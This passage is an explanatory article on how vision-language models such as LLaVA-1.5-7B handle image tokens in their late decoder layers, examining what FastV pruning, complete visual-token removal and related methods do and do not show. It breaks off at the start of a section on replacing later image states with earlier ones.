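# What visual token pruning shows about image processing in the late layers of vision-language models

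## How does an image pass through a vision-language model, and what is being claimed about the late layers?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and outputs text. In the dominant design, an image encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, which a large language model processes in one sequence with the words of the question. Each vector represents a patch of the image and is called a visual token, or image token. One image can produce several hundred of them, which adds a lot of computation. To reduce this computation, engineers use visual token pruning, which deletes many or all of the visual tokens partway through the language model and hardly worsens its answers on common benchmarks.

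Some researchers have concluded from this that the later layers must not be processing the image, since they can do without it. This causal claim is harder to support than it looks, partly because "processing the image" can mean several things. Following one picture and one question through one model helps distinguish these meanings.

### One picture in LLaVA-1.5-7B

A large share of the experiments on visual tokens use LLaVA-1.5-7B, a simple, open model from 2023 that is far from the best available. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, built it from an image encoder, a small connecting network and the language model Vicuna-7B. In one example from their paper, the input is a photograph of a man, a question about the colour of his shirt and an instruction to answer in a single word or phrase, and the answer is "Yellow".

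The encoder is a version of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. It takes the photograph at 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into squares 14 pixels wide, which gives 24 rows of 24, or 576 patches. CLIP has 24 layers (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) lists the depths of both CLIP and the language model), in which every patch can exchange information with every other. So the vector for a patch of shirt already contains some information about the man wearing it before it reaches the language model.

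The connecting network, or projector, then converts each of the 576 vectors into one the same size as a word embedding, which is the vector a language model looks up for a word. The original LLaVA, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), used a single matrix for this, while LLaVA-1.5 uses two layers. The resulting visual tokens are still not words. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* that the projector's output has no readable meaning when decoded through the vocabulary.

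The language model then receives a single sequence. *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the pruning method FastV, gives the order as a system prompt (a fixed general message to the model), the visual tokens, the user's question, and the model's answer so far. The 576 positions that hold visual tokens are the image positions, and the rest are the text positions.

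This sequence passes through 32 decoder layers, which are transformer blocks with the same structure but different weights. "Late layers" here means roughly the last third of the decoder, or about layers 22 to 32 in this model. Chen and colleagues use "deep" for everything after layer 2, and confusing the two terms can make a result about layer 3 sound like a result about layer 30.

### What a layer can do to a position

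At every position the model keeps a running vector, and each layer adds to it. If h(i, ℓ) is the vector at position i after layer ℓ, then

h(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + f(i, ℓ)

where a is the output of the layer's attention module and f is the output of its feed-forward module. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Because layers add to the stream and do not overwrite it, information stays there unless some later layer actively removes it. A vector after layer 30 of 32 may therefore still contain something that layer 3 wrote, whether or not any layer in between had a use for it.

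The two modules have different reach. The feed-forward module takes the vector at one position and computes an addition for that same position. The attention module looks at other positions. For each position it computes a score against every position in the sequence, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up information from those positions in proportion to the weights:

weights = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M)

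Q and K hold the query and key vectors that the layer computes from the positions' current states, and d is the dimension of these vectors. M is the causal mask. Its entries are zero where a position attends to itself or an earlier position, and minus infinity where it would attend to a later one, so the weight on every later position is exactly zero.

Attention is the only module that lets one position affect another, as Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) stress in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*. Together with the attention mask, this restricts where image information can go.

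The question comes after the image, so the image positions can never attend to it. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) concludes that the states at image positions depend only on the image and the system prompt before it, which stays the same from question to question. The vectors for the shirt are therefore the same at each of the 32 layers whether the user asks about the shirt or about the number of windows behind the man. Any processing that picks out the shirt because the question is about it has to happen at the text positions.

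A text position after the image, such as the one that holds the word "shirt", starts as a word embedding from a lookup table and contains no information about the photograph. The feed-forward module can't add any, because it operates only on the vector already at that position. Attention can, but only by adding information from an earlier position whose own state depends on the image. That is either an image position or another text position that received image information in an earlier layer. For example, the word "wearing", later in the question, could receive the colour directly from the shirt patches, or from "shirt" some layers after "shirt" had received it. The system prompt comes before the image, so its positions can never hold information about the image.

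By the time an experimenter deletes the visual tokens, text positions may already hold some of the information those tokens contained.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

In the first of two phases, prompt processing, the model passes all positions of the system prompt, image and question through its 32 layers together. After the last layer, it takes only the vector at the last position, multiplies it by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, and gets a probability for every possible next token. In the example, "Yellow" has the highest probability.

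The model then generates one token at a time. Each new token is added to the end of the sequence and goes through the 32 layers by itself, attending in each layer to what the model has stored for the earlier positions. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, point out that the states of the image and the question stay fixed from here on. They list three routes that visual information can take: from image to question, from image to generated tokens, and from question to generated tokens.

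If a one-word answer such as "Yellow" is a single token, it is determined by the end of prompt processing, before any generated token has gone through the layers. The image can therefore influence it only through the route from image to question, in a single pass. When the model generates a paragraph of description, each new token adds a position that can attend to the image positions again in every layer. Deleting visual tokens from the late layers thus removes far more opportunities for the image to influence a long answer than a one-word answer, so answer length is a variable in the experiment even when it isn't treated as one.

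### Four ways to look inside

Researchers study these flows with four methods.

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, trained to predict a property such as an object count from the model's internal states at one layer. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026), for instance, trains probes on the state at the last prompt position and scores them on examples held out from training. If a probe succeeds, the property is decodable at that layer, meaning it can be recovered from the states whether or not the model uses it.

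Ablation means removing or overwriting part of a model's internal state to see what gets worse. Neo and colleagues overwrite chosen visual tokens with an average visual token, while *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models* (2026) substitutes average activations layer by layer, separately for image and text positions. Pruning is also a form of ablation, but it removes the tokens from the sequence instead of overwriting them.

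Attention knockout blocks chosen positions from attending to others in chosen layers. The researcher adds minus-infinity entries to the attention mask, for example so that no question position can attend to any image position in one group of layers. All the tokens stay in place, and every other connection keeps working.

Activation patching copies internal states from a run on one input into a run on another and checks whether the answer changes to match the first input. If states from a photograph of a blue shirt are copied into the run on a yellow one and the answer changes to "Blue", those states carried information that the answer depends on. The result applies only to the layer and positions that were patched.

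The last three are interventions, because they change the computation and measure the result. A probe leaves the computation alone.

### The argument from pruning

With the pipeline in view, the argument under examination has four steps:

1. An experimenter deletes visual tokens after some decoder layer K. K is the pruning layer, and the share of tokens deleted is the pruning ratio R. When R is 100 per cent, this is complete removal, and only the text positions continue.
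2. The model's accuracy hardly changes.
3. So the layers after K did not need the deleted tokens.
4. So the layers after K do no visual processing.

Not everyone who prunes tokens goes as far as step 4. Chen and colleagues propose removing the tokens because they receive little attention, with the aim of making the model faster. *VisiPruner* (2025) stays near step 3, stating that vision tokens can be safely discarded after a certain layer. *HiDrop* (2026) comes closer to step 4, describing the deep layers as a "language-dominant" stage that can operate without direct access to visual information.

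The term "visual processing" is ambiguous. A late layer could be doing at least three things with an image, so the claim that late layers do no visual processing means different things depending on which of them it denies.

The **updating claim** is that late layers make no useful change to the states at image positions. If it is false, a late layer might, for example, sharpen the vectors at the shirt patches so that a later layer can pick up the colour more easily. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) makes a claim of this kind. It patched early visual states into late layers, found that the output barely changed, and concluded that visual representations undergo "little to no transformation". *LatentLens* (2026) also supports the claim, but with a measurement rather than an intervention. It found that visual tokens stay close to their starting vectors, with a cosine similarity often above 0.8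 through the middle of the decoder, while text tokens often fall below 0.4 within the first few layers. This support is weaker because most of it concerns the layers before the late ones, and a small change in direction could still be useful.

The **reading claim** is that late layers carry no needed information from image positions to text positions. In the shirt example, this claim would be false if a text position still had to attend to the shirt patches in a late layer to get the colour, even if the late layers left those patches unchanged.

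The **use claim** is that late layers do no necessary work on visual information already held at text positions. Suppose that by the middle of the decoder, the question positions hold the information that the man's shirt is yellow and his trousers are blue. The model still has to select the shirt's colour and turn it into the word "Yellow". If late layers do that, they are working on information from the image without using any image position.

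The reading claim implies the updating claim, because if no late layer carries needed information away from the image positions, changes that late layers make there can't affect the answer. The reverse does not hold, because image states might be finished by layer 10 of 32 and still be read at layer 28. Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026) test the two claims separately in *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*. To test updating, they combine image states from an earlier layer with text states from a later layer and let the rest of the model run. To test reading, they remove the image tokens after a chosen layer. They warn that "interchangeability alone does not imply that image tokens are dispensable".

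The use claim does not follow from either of the other two claims, and the usual explanation for why pruning does so little harm counts against it. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) argues that blocking a visual pathway late can have a small effect because the evidence has already moved into the question positions, where the late layers continue to reason with it. *HiDrop* likewise says that the deep layers rely on representations of image and text that were fused in the middle layers. If so, the reading claim is true of the late layers, but the use claim is false and "no visual processing" describes these layers poorly. Deleting tokens at image positions does not test the use claim either, because the text positions keep everything they had collected up to layer K.

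### Why it matters which claim is true

Each claim would justify a different way to reduce computation. If only the updating claim holds, an engineer could stop updating the image states partway through the model but would have to keep them for later layers to read. If the reading claim holds, the engineer could remove the image tokens before the late layers. Only the use claim would suggest that the model can answer visual questions without its late layers.

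The difference also matters to anyone who wants to find where in a model an answer is determined, whether to correct an error or to steer the output. Training a probe at every layer shows where a property is easiest to read off, but the answer may depend on a different layer. *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports such a sweep over Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 36 decoder layers numbered from 0. Probe accuracy for telling tasks apart peaked at 99.37 per cent at layer 21, and the researchers chose that layer for their interventions. They based the choice not only on the probe but also on how much interventions at several layers changed the answers.

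## What did FastV delete, and how much accuracy was lost?

After an early layer of the language model, usually layer 2, FastV deletes the visual tokens that receive the least attention. At its best-known setting, it deletes half of all visual tokens, and average scores barely change. Chen and colleagues designed FastV after measuring where attention goes while LLaVA-1.5-7B writes an answer.

### The attention measurements

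They sampled 1,000 image-text pairs from four datasets: Flickr30K (image captions), PCA-Bench (decisions in driving, household robotics and games), A-OKVQA (questions about images) and MMMU (college-level questions with images). The model wrote a response to each pair. For every output token i and every layer j, they added up the attention weights on four kinds of token: system prompt, image, user's question and earlier output. These four sums add up to one:

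α_sys(i, j) + α_img(i, j) + α_ins(i, j) + α_out(i, j) = 1

From these sums they computed two statistics. Attention allocation is the total attention that one kind of token receives in a layer over the n tokens of the response. For image tokens it is

λ_img(j) = Σᵢ α_img(i, j)

and dividing by n turns it into a share. Attention efficiency is the same total per token of that kind:

ε_img(j) = Σᵢ α_img(i, j) / |img|

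where |img| is the number of image tokens. They averaged both statistics over the 1,000 pairs and over the attention heads, which are the parallel attention computations inside a layer.

Image tokens made up 64 per cent of the input on average. In layers 3 to 32, however, the system prompt received 85 per cent of the attention, and an average system-prompt token received 472 times as much as an average image token, so all 576 image tokens together received only about 1.2 times as much as one system-prompt token. In the first two layers, an image token received about half as much attention as a system-prompt token.

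These averages cover only attention from output tokens, so they leave out the question positions, through which the image reaches a one-word answer. They also combine 30 layers that behave differently. *LearnPruner* (Takezoe, Li and colleagues, 2026) found in attention maps from LLaVA-1.5 that prompt words attend to the image regions they relate to in the middle layers, while uninformative regions receive most of the attention in the shallow and deep layers.

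### The anchor-token hypothesis

Chen and colleagues suggest that images are so redundant that the early layers can gather the information relevant to the question into a few non-image "anchor" tokens. Deeper layers would then attend to the anchors and mostly ignore the image. As evidence, they cite attention maps in which a few input tokens, mainly in the system prompt, receive strong attention throughout the response.

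But system-prompt positions can't be anchors that summarise the image, however much attention they receive, because they come before it. Such anchors would have to be in the question or the answer so far. The hypothesis may be right about those positions, but the 85 per cent figure doesn't support it.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues deleted the first half of the system prompt. The model's score on the captioning benchmark Nocaps fell from 100.3 to 17.5, and on A-OKVQA and MMMU it no longer gave answers they could score. They connect this to earlier work on text-only language models, in which the first four tokens mattered most. A plausible explanation is that a head's attention weights have to sum to one even when no token is relevant to it, and the model has learned to put the weight on the first tokens in that case.

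Low attention to image tokens doesn't by itself show that they have little influence either. What an attention head adds at position i is based on

Σⱼ w(i, j) · v(j)

where w(i, j) is the weight on position j and v(j) is the value vector computed from that position's state. A small weight can matter if the value vector is large, or if later layers are sensitive to its direction. A large weight adds almost nothing if the value vector is close to zero. Averaging over heads hides more. Suppose one head out of 32 puts half its weight on the patches of the yellow shirt while the others ignore them. The average weight on the shirt is then under 2 per cent, although that head might supply the colour. Deleting the tokens is a better test, because it changes the computation.

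### How FastV works

FastV needs no retraining. It has two settings, the pruning layer K and the pruning ratio R, and it works as follows:

1. The model runs all positions through the first K layers as usual.
2. FastV gives each visual token a score based on the attention it receives around layer K.
3. It ranks the visual tokens by score and deletes the lowest R per cent.
4. The remaining visual tokens and all the text tokens continue through the other layers.

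Endo, Wang and Yeung-Levy (2024) note in *Feather the Throttle* that the remaining tokens keep their original position information. K can also be 0, in which case FastV deletes tokens at random before the language model starts.

Papers describe the score differently. Chen and colleagues define it as the average attention a token receives from all other tokens. Endo and colleagues write that, in practice, it is the attention received from the last text token. *Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) also describes the last-token rule, although its pseudocode takes a mean.

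The difference matters because attention from the last text token can depend on the user's question, while attention from image positions is the same whatever the user asks. Takezoe and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on LLaVA-1.5-7B, using an attention map from one layer to choose which image tokens to keep and deleting the other 90 per cent at layer 2. For almost every layer the map came from, scores from the last token, or from text tokens generally, were a better guide to which tokens to keep than scores that included attention from image tokens.

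Performance also depended on which layer supplied the attention map. Maps from layer 8 and the middle layers after it preserved over 95 per cent of the model's original performance, even though the tokens were still deleted at layer 2. Maps from shallower layers preserved less. So when FastV deletes 90 per cent of the tokens using attention from layer 2, part of the accuracy loss comes from keeping the wrong tokens. *Evading Visual Aphasia* (2026) similarly estimates that attention in shallow layers underrates between 50 and 90 important visual tokens per example.

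### How much computation it saves

Chen and colleagues estimate the cost of one layer, in floating-point operations, as

C(n) = 4nd² + 2n²d + 2ndm

where n is the number of tokens, d is the size of the vector at each position and m is the inner size of the feed-forward module. The first term covers the matrices that attention applies to each token, the second covers the comparisons between pairs of tokens, and the third covers the feed-forward module. If FastV reduces n tokens to n̂ = (1 − R)n after layer K of T, the share of computation it saves is

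1 − [K·C(n) + (T − K)·C(n̂)] / [T·C(n)]

With K = 2, R = 50 per cent and T = 32, two layers process 576 visual tokens and 30 layers process 288. If halving the tokens exactly halved a layer's compute, the total would be (2 + 30 × 0.5)/32, or 53.1 per cent of the original, a reduction of 46.9 per cent. The actual reduction is slightly larger because the n² term falls to a quarter. With this model's dimensions (d = 4,096 and m = 11,008), a layer uses 49.3 per cent as much compute with 288 tokens as with 576, so the total falls by 47.6 per cent. Chen and colleagues report a reduction of about 45 per cent. The formula gives that figure if n also includes about 36 text tokens, which FastV does not prune.

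FastV can reduce running time by less than it reduces computation. Wen and colleagues used it to cut the visual tokens in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a higher-resolution successor to LLaVA-1.5, from 2,880 to 320. The estimated operations fell to 12.8 per cent of the original, but the running time only halved. One likely reason is that FastV needs the full attention map to rank tokens, so it is incompatible with a widely used fast implementation of attention.

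### Results by task

Chen and colleagues give these results for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Setting | Nocaps | Flickr30K | A-OKVQA | MMMU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 99.8 | 67.9 | 76.7 | 34.8 | 69.8 |
| K = 2, R = 50% | 99.7 | 67.5 | 77.0 | 34.4 | 69.7 |
| K = 2, R = 75% | 94.6 | 63.6 | 75.5 | 34.8 | 67.1 |
| K = 2, R = 90% | 72.1 | 43.7 | 70.1 | 35.0 | 55.2 |
| K = 3, R = 90% | 87.2 | 55.8 | 71.9 | 34.8 | 62.4 |
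| K = 5, R = 90% | 88.6 | 59.3 | 70.6 | 33.9 | 63.1 |

The average combines two kinds of score, so it is not an accuracy. Nocaps and Flickr30K are captioning tasks scored with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people and can exceed 100. The A-OKVQA and MMMU scores are percentages of correct answers.

Deleting half the tokens lowers the average score by 0.1 points, and deleting 90 per cent lowers it by 14.6. Captioning accounts for almost nine-tenths of the larger drop, while A-OKVQA falls by 6.6 points and MMMU doesn't fall. The MMMU result is weak evidence that the deleted tokens were unnecessary, though, because the model scores only 34.8 with the whole image and may have been getting little from the tokens before any were deleted.

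Captioning differs from the A-OKVQA test in at least two ways. A caption has to cover the whole scene, while a question may concern one object. The model also attends to the image positions again for each new token of a caption, whereas the A-OKVQA prompt asks only for the letter of the correct option. The table doesn't show how much each difference matters. Later tests also found that FastV hurts captioning more than question answering. Luan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Cue Adaptive Visual Token Pruning for Large Vision-Language Models*, ran FastV at a high pruning ratio on the same model. The captioning score on Nocaps fell from 105.8 to 74.2, while the score on VizWiz, a set of questions about images, went from 54.2 to 54.9.

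At R = 90 per cent, pruning at layer 3 instead of layer 2 recovers 7.2 points of the average score, and pruning at layer 5 recovers only another 0.7. Keeping all the visual tokens in layer 3 helps, perhaps because text positions collect more image information there, or because that layer's attention scores are a better guide to which tokens to keep. The experiment changes both at once, so it can't separate the two explanations.

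Larger and differently built models gave similar results at K = 2. LLaVA-1.5-13B averaged 73.6 both without pruning and at R = 50 per cent, and 65.3 at R = 90 per cent. Qwen-VL-Chat-7B averaged 69.7 without pruning, 69.2 at R = 50 per cent and 61.7 at R = 90 per cent. InstructBLIP, which compresses the image into fewer tokens before the language model receives it, was a little more sensitive to pruning. Its score on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, fell from 45.46 to 43.12 at R = 50 per cent, and delaying the deletion to layer 5 raised it to 44.39. Chen and colleagues think the earlier compression had already lost some of the image's information, so that FastV has to be applied more cautiously.

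The MME benchmark scores different skills separately. When FastV deleted half of LLaVA-1.5-13B's visual tokens after layer 2, the model's scores for counting and position stayed at 155.00 and 133.33, and its score for reading text rose from 125.00 to 132.50. On video questions, Video-LLaVA's average accuracy rose from 48 to 49 per cent. Gains this small may be noise, but deleting half the tokens did no visible harm on a wide range of tasks.

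### Half the visual tokens were still there

When R is 50 per cent, the other 288 visual tokens pass through all 30 remaining layers. Each of those layers can still update the states at these image positions, and text positions can still attend to them. The headline result therefore shows that layers 3 to 32 can work with half the visual tokens, but it doesn't test what a decoder does without any. Every one of those layers could still be using the image. Even at R = 90 per cent, about 58 visual tokens remain.

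The result also isn't specific to the late layers, because FastV deletes the tokens from layer 3 onwards, so the middle and late layers lose the same tokens. Testing the reading claim for layers 22 to 32 would require keeping all the visual tokens in the earlier layers and removing them all just before layer 22.

### Deleting tokens at random

If FastV worked because attention identifies the tokens that matter, deleting random tokens should do much more harm. Chen and colleagues tested this on a retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B at K = 2 and R = 50 per cent:

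| Tokens deleted | Nocaps | Flickr30K | A-OKVQA | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.3 | 70.2 | 78.5 | 34.5 |
| Lowest-ranked half | 100.1 | 70.0 | 78.4 | 34.6 |
| Random half | 99.5 | 68.3 | 78.2 | 34.2 |

Ranked deletion lowers scores by 0.1 points on average, and random deletion lowers them by 0.8. Chen and colleagues take this difference as support for the ranking, which does help a little, mostly on Flickr30K. But random deletion is nearly harmless too, so redundancy among the visual tokens must explain most of the result.

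If each patch has a 50 per cent chance of deletion, an object that covers ten patches has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing all ten. If each patch has a 90 per cent chance of deletion, the object's chance of losing all ten is about 35 per cent. This rough calculation understates the redundancy, because neighbouring patches have already exchanged information in the image encoder, and text positions can collect some of that information in the first two layers.

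At higher pruning ratios, random deletion outperforms FastV. Wen and colleagues compared the two on LLaVA-1.5-7B over eight benchmarks. With 75 per cent of the visual tokens deleted, the model kept 95.0 per cent of its original performance under random deletion and 89.8 per cent under FastV. With 88.9 per cent deleted, it kept 89.1 per cent and 78.2 per cent respectively. Wen and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to FastV's tendency to keep tokens near the bottom of the image, which leaves other areas poorly covered.

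The attention scores do carry some information, however. When Wen and colleagues kept the tokens with the least attention instead of the most, the model retained only 70.8 per cent of its performance at the lower ratio and 61.8 per cent at the higher one. *RI-Prune* (2026) measured how much the retained tokens contribute to predicting the correct answer to questions about several images, and found that FastV's tokens contributed only marginally more than random ones.

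So a small loss of accuracy under FastV is poor evidence that the deleted tokens were irrelevant to the question, because the remaining tokens may often have contained enough of the same information.

### Varying the layer and the ratio

Chen and colleagues also varied K and R together on LLaVA-1.5-13B, using OCR-VQA, a benchmark of questions about text in images. Deleting fewer tokens improved the score when K was small, but changing R made little difference when K was large. They conclude that image tokens are highly redundant in deep layers.

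The score may stay flat when K is large because the remaining visual tokens contain the same information as the deleted ones, so it doesn't matter how many FastV keeps. Another possible explanation is that the text positions have already collected what they needed before layer K, which would make the remaining tokens unnecessary too. Only the second explanation predicts that the score would stay flat with no visual tokens left.

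The benchmark, OCR-VQA, also limits what this result can show about later deletions. On a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, the model scored 0.55 with all its visual tokens, 0.55 when FastV deleted half of them after layer 2 (K = 2), and 0.54 when it deleted three-quarters. Because even this early deletion barely lowered the score, the benchmark could show little harm from a later one.

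### FastV as a baseline

These are 2024 results on models from 2023, but FastV is still a common baseline for new pruning methods. Researchers usually run it at harsher settings than the one that made it well known. Endo and colleagues prune after layer 3 and delete up to 90 per cent of the visual tokens. *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision Language Models* (2025) compares methods at a budget of 128 visual tokens. Takezoe and colleagues report that FastV keeps 82.1 per cent of LLaVA-1.5-7B's performance at an average budget of 128 tokens and 71.4 per cent at an average of 64. According to Luan and colleagues, the usual limit for methods of this kind is a reduction of around 50 per cent, and performance often drops substantially beyond that.

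Papers report different scores for FastV. With 64 tokens on LLaVA-1.5-7B, Wen and colleagues list a score of 64.9 on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, while Takezoe and colleagues list 51.1. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the image, they list 58.6 and 48.0, respectively. Differences in implementation, or in how researchers count the token budget, could explain these gaps. A percentage for FastV should therefore be given with its model, benchmarks and settings.

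Results on newer models depend partly on how much the model compresses the image before FastV deletes tokens. Qwen2-VL merges every four neighbouring patches into one visual token, so deleting a token can remove more information. When Wen and colleagues applied FastV to the 7B version, the model kept 94.0 per cent of its performance with two-thirds of the visual tokens deleted, and 84.0 per cent with 88.9 per cent deleted.

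## What happens when every image token is removed after a given layer?

FastV keeps some visual tokens in the later layers, whereas complete removal keeps none. After layer K, the only image information left is what the text positions have already collected. If accuracy does not drop, the later layers did not need to read the image positions for that task. They did not need to update those positions either, because an update can affect the answer only if the text positions later read it.

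A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret. It usually means that later layers were still using the image tokens, but earlier layers may have already finished computing those tokens' states, which would not contradict the updating claim. Removing the tokens can also disturb the model directly, because the attention weight they received shifts to the remaining tokens. Complete removal doesn't require ranking the tokens, so the drop can't come from keeping the wrong ones.

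### Visual Tokens Withdrawal

In *Boosting Multimodal Large Language Models with Visual Tokens Withdrawal for Rapid Inference*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) deleted all the visual tokens about halfway through several models, and the models' scores barely changed. They attribute this to information migration, in which the question and answer positions attend to the image and absorb visual information over several layers, until the model no longer needs the image positions.

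They tested this hypothesis on LLaVA-1.5-7B with MME, which asks yes-or-no questions about images:

| What the model received | MME score |
|---|---|
| The image in all 32 layers | 1866.10 |
| The image in layers 1–16 only | 1872.43 |
| No image | 970.89 |
| A blank white image in layers 1–16 only | 845.39 |

By layer 16 of 32, the text positions held enough information for the model to answer as well as usual. The blank image led to a lower score than no image, which Lin and colleagues attribute to misleading information also migrating to the text positions. They conclude that migration happens "within the first few layers", but this experiment tests only one depth, in the middle of the decoder. MME scores also depend only partly on the image, since the model gets 52 per cent of its usual score without one.

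To choose the withdrawal layer for a new task, they take 20 examples and compare the model's output probabilities with and without withdrawal at each candidate layer, starting from layer 5. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D(P ‖ Q_K) = Σₓ P(x) log [P(x) / Q_K(x)]

where P(x) is the probability that the full model gives to token x, and Q_K(x) is the probability it gives when the visual tokens leave at layer K. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. The rule picks the first layer where it falls below 0.003. On ScienceQA with LLaVA-1.5-7B, this gives layer 15 and an accuracy of 69.70, against 69.61 for the full model. A looser threshold of 0.006 gives layer 12 and an accuracy of 69.01.

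In their main comparison with FastV, Lin and colleagues set K by hand instead, so that their method would use less computation. The table shows those results for three LLaVA models and two models from other families. MMBench is a broad multiple-choice test.

| Model and setting | POPE | MME | MMBench | AI2D | ScienceQA | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, all 32 layers | 85.83 | 1866.10 | 64.09 | 55.21 | 69.61 | 35.60 |
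| K = 16 | 85.96 | 1872.43 | 64.00 | 55.44 | 69.66 | 36.30 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, all 40 layers | 86.02 | 1827.26 | 68.73 | 59.26 | 72.83 | 34.90 |
| K = 20 | 85.93 | 1828.79 | 68.81 | 59.39 | 72.88 | 34.90 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, all 32 layers | 86.44 | 1846.33 | 67.18 | 65.31 | 70.15 | 35.30 |
| K = 16 | 86.33 | 1857.35 | 67.18 | 65.35 | 70.00 | 35.70 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, all 28 layers | 87.86 | 1880.74 | 71.90 | 72.02 | 77.69 | 36.00 |
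| K = 18 | 87.83 | 1888.43 | 70.03 | 71.70 | 77.94 | 37.00 |
| InternVL2-4B, all 32 layers | 84.60 | 2073.49 | 77.49 | 78.89 | 96.33 | 45.77 |
| K = 16 | 84.31 | 2081.02 | 77.49 | 79.05 | 96.23 | 45.22 |

The largest loss is 1.87 points, for Qwen2-VL-2B on MMBench. This result is much stronger evidence for the reading claim than FastV's results, because the second half of the decoder has no visual tokens.

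The strength of this evidence depends on the benchmark. As a control, Lin and colleagues removed the tokens from LLaVA-1.5-7B at a random layer between 8 and 24. POPE fell from 85.83 to 76.05 and MMBench from 64.09 to 55.61, but AI2D, ScienceQA and MMMU each moved by half a point or less. Because those three scores barely change even when the removal is badly timed, their stability at layer 16 is weak evidence. The POPE and MMBench results are stronger evidence, because removing the tokens early enough does lower those scores.

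Lin and colleagues also tried withdrawal on LISA, a model that outlines the object a question refers to. The overlap between its outlines and the correct ones stayed at 0.88 for the 7B version with K = 16. But LISA draws its outlines with a separate segmentation network that receives the image directly, so its language model only has to indicate which object to outline.

They report slight losses on MME's questions about position, posters and text, and say that more complex tasks may need more layers for the migration. An engineer would then have to keep the visual tokens through more layers and save less computation.

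### Different questions need the image for different numbers of layers

In *Accelerating Multimodal Large Language Models via Dynamic Visual-Token Exit and Empirical Findings*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that how early all visual tokens can be removed depends on the task. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, they could remove them at about layer 16 of 32 for ScienceQA, but only at about layer 25 for TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs. On GQA, which asks about objects in photographs and how they relate, removing them at layer 24 lowered accuracy by 0.5 per cent.

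Their method, dynamic visual-token exit, chooses the layer separately for each input. It leaves the vision-language model unchanged and adds small networks that decide when to remove the image:

1. At each layer, a small network receives the state at the last text position and the average of the other text states.
2. It predicts whether the model still needs the visual tokens.
3. If the prediction is "exit", the method deletes all of them, and the text positions continue through the remaining layers.

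To train these networks, Wu and colleagues removed the visual tokens at randomly chosen layers and checked the answer. They counted a layer as a safe exit if the answer exactly matched the full model's and the model's confidence in it was high enough.

The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B were:

| Benchmark | Average exit layer (of 32) | Full model | With dynamic exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 13.4 | 69.4 | 69.6 |
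| GQA | 16.4 | 62.0 | 60.0 |
| TextVQA | 19.7 | 58.2 | 56.6 |
| MM-Vet | 21.1 | 30.5 | 31.9 |

MM-Vet, which requires longer answers that combine several skills, has the latest average exit. The training rule may contribute to this, since a long answer is less likely than a short one to stay exactly the same. The method lowered the POPE score from 85.9 to 81.6, so its exits are sometimes too early.

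Wu and colleagues also trained exit networks on other inputs. When a network received only the average image state, the average exit layer was nearly the same for all four benchmarks, between 21.0 and 21.7. This makes sense because the image states in LLaVA are the same whatever the user asks, while the model's need for the image depends on what the question requires and what the text positions have collected so far.

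### Accounts that divide the decoder into stages

*VisiPruner* divides the decoder into three stages. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the shallow layers identify the type of task from the question. Starting around layer 9, the middle layers transfer information from a few important visual tokens to the text. The deep layers then turn the result into a well-formed answer.

The paper's removal tests on GQA show roughly where the last stage begins. Discarding all visual tokens from layer 20 onwards lowered accuracy from 61.95 to 59.13, but discarding them from layer 26 lowered it only to 61.91. Lin and colleagues found no loss from removal at layer 16, but they didn't test GQA. The difference shows how much the earliest safe layer for removal depends on the questions.

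*VisiPruner* also removes all image tokens without retraining the model. In the middle layers, it keeps an average of 10.3 of the 576 visual tokens, selected by how much each one changes the attention output at the last prompt position. It then removes the remaining tokens once they have had no measurable effect on that position for two layers in a row, which happens at layer 23.9 on average. The first step lowers the GQA score from 62.0 to 61.3, and the second lowers it to 61.0.

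In a training-free test on the same model, *HiDrop* found almost no loss from removing every image token beyond layer 24. Performance was slightly below the original at layer 25 and matched it at layer 26. The two papers share several authors, so their agreement isn't fully independent, but the result fits the small loss that Wu and colleagues found at layer 24. For GQA, the reading claim therefore holds for roughly the last seven layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Layers 20 to 25 still read something useful from the image for some questions, and a few of these layers are in the last third of the decoder.

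Accounts that divide image processing into stages disagree more about the early layers than the late ones. Yin, Si and Wang, in *Lifting the Veil on Visual Information Flow in MLLMs*, argue that most visual information enters the question positions in the shallow layers, after which image positions mainly exchange information with each other. Wu and colleagues describe an early exchange between image and text, then a pause, then a second exchange. *VisiPruner* finds no meaningful transfer in the shallow layers. Removing image tokens in late layers can't settle this dispute, because on each account the text positions could have the visual information they need well before the last layer.

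An example from *VisiPruner* suggests what the deep layers do without the image. The researchers asked LLaVA-1.5-7B for all the text in a picture of a shop called Luxmi Jewellers. After each layer, they applied the model's output matrix to the state at the last prompt position to see which words scored highest. At layer 25 of 32, "Lux" was near the top. By layer 32, "The" had overtaken it, and the model began its answer with "The scene text is". The paper calls this linguistic alignment, but layers that adjust when a word from the image is output are still processing visual information, which is now held at a text position. If this example is typical, it counts against the use claim.

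### Early image states can replace later ones

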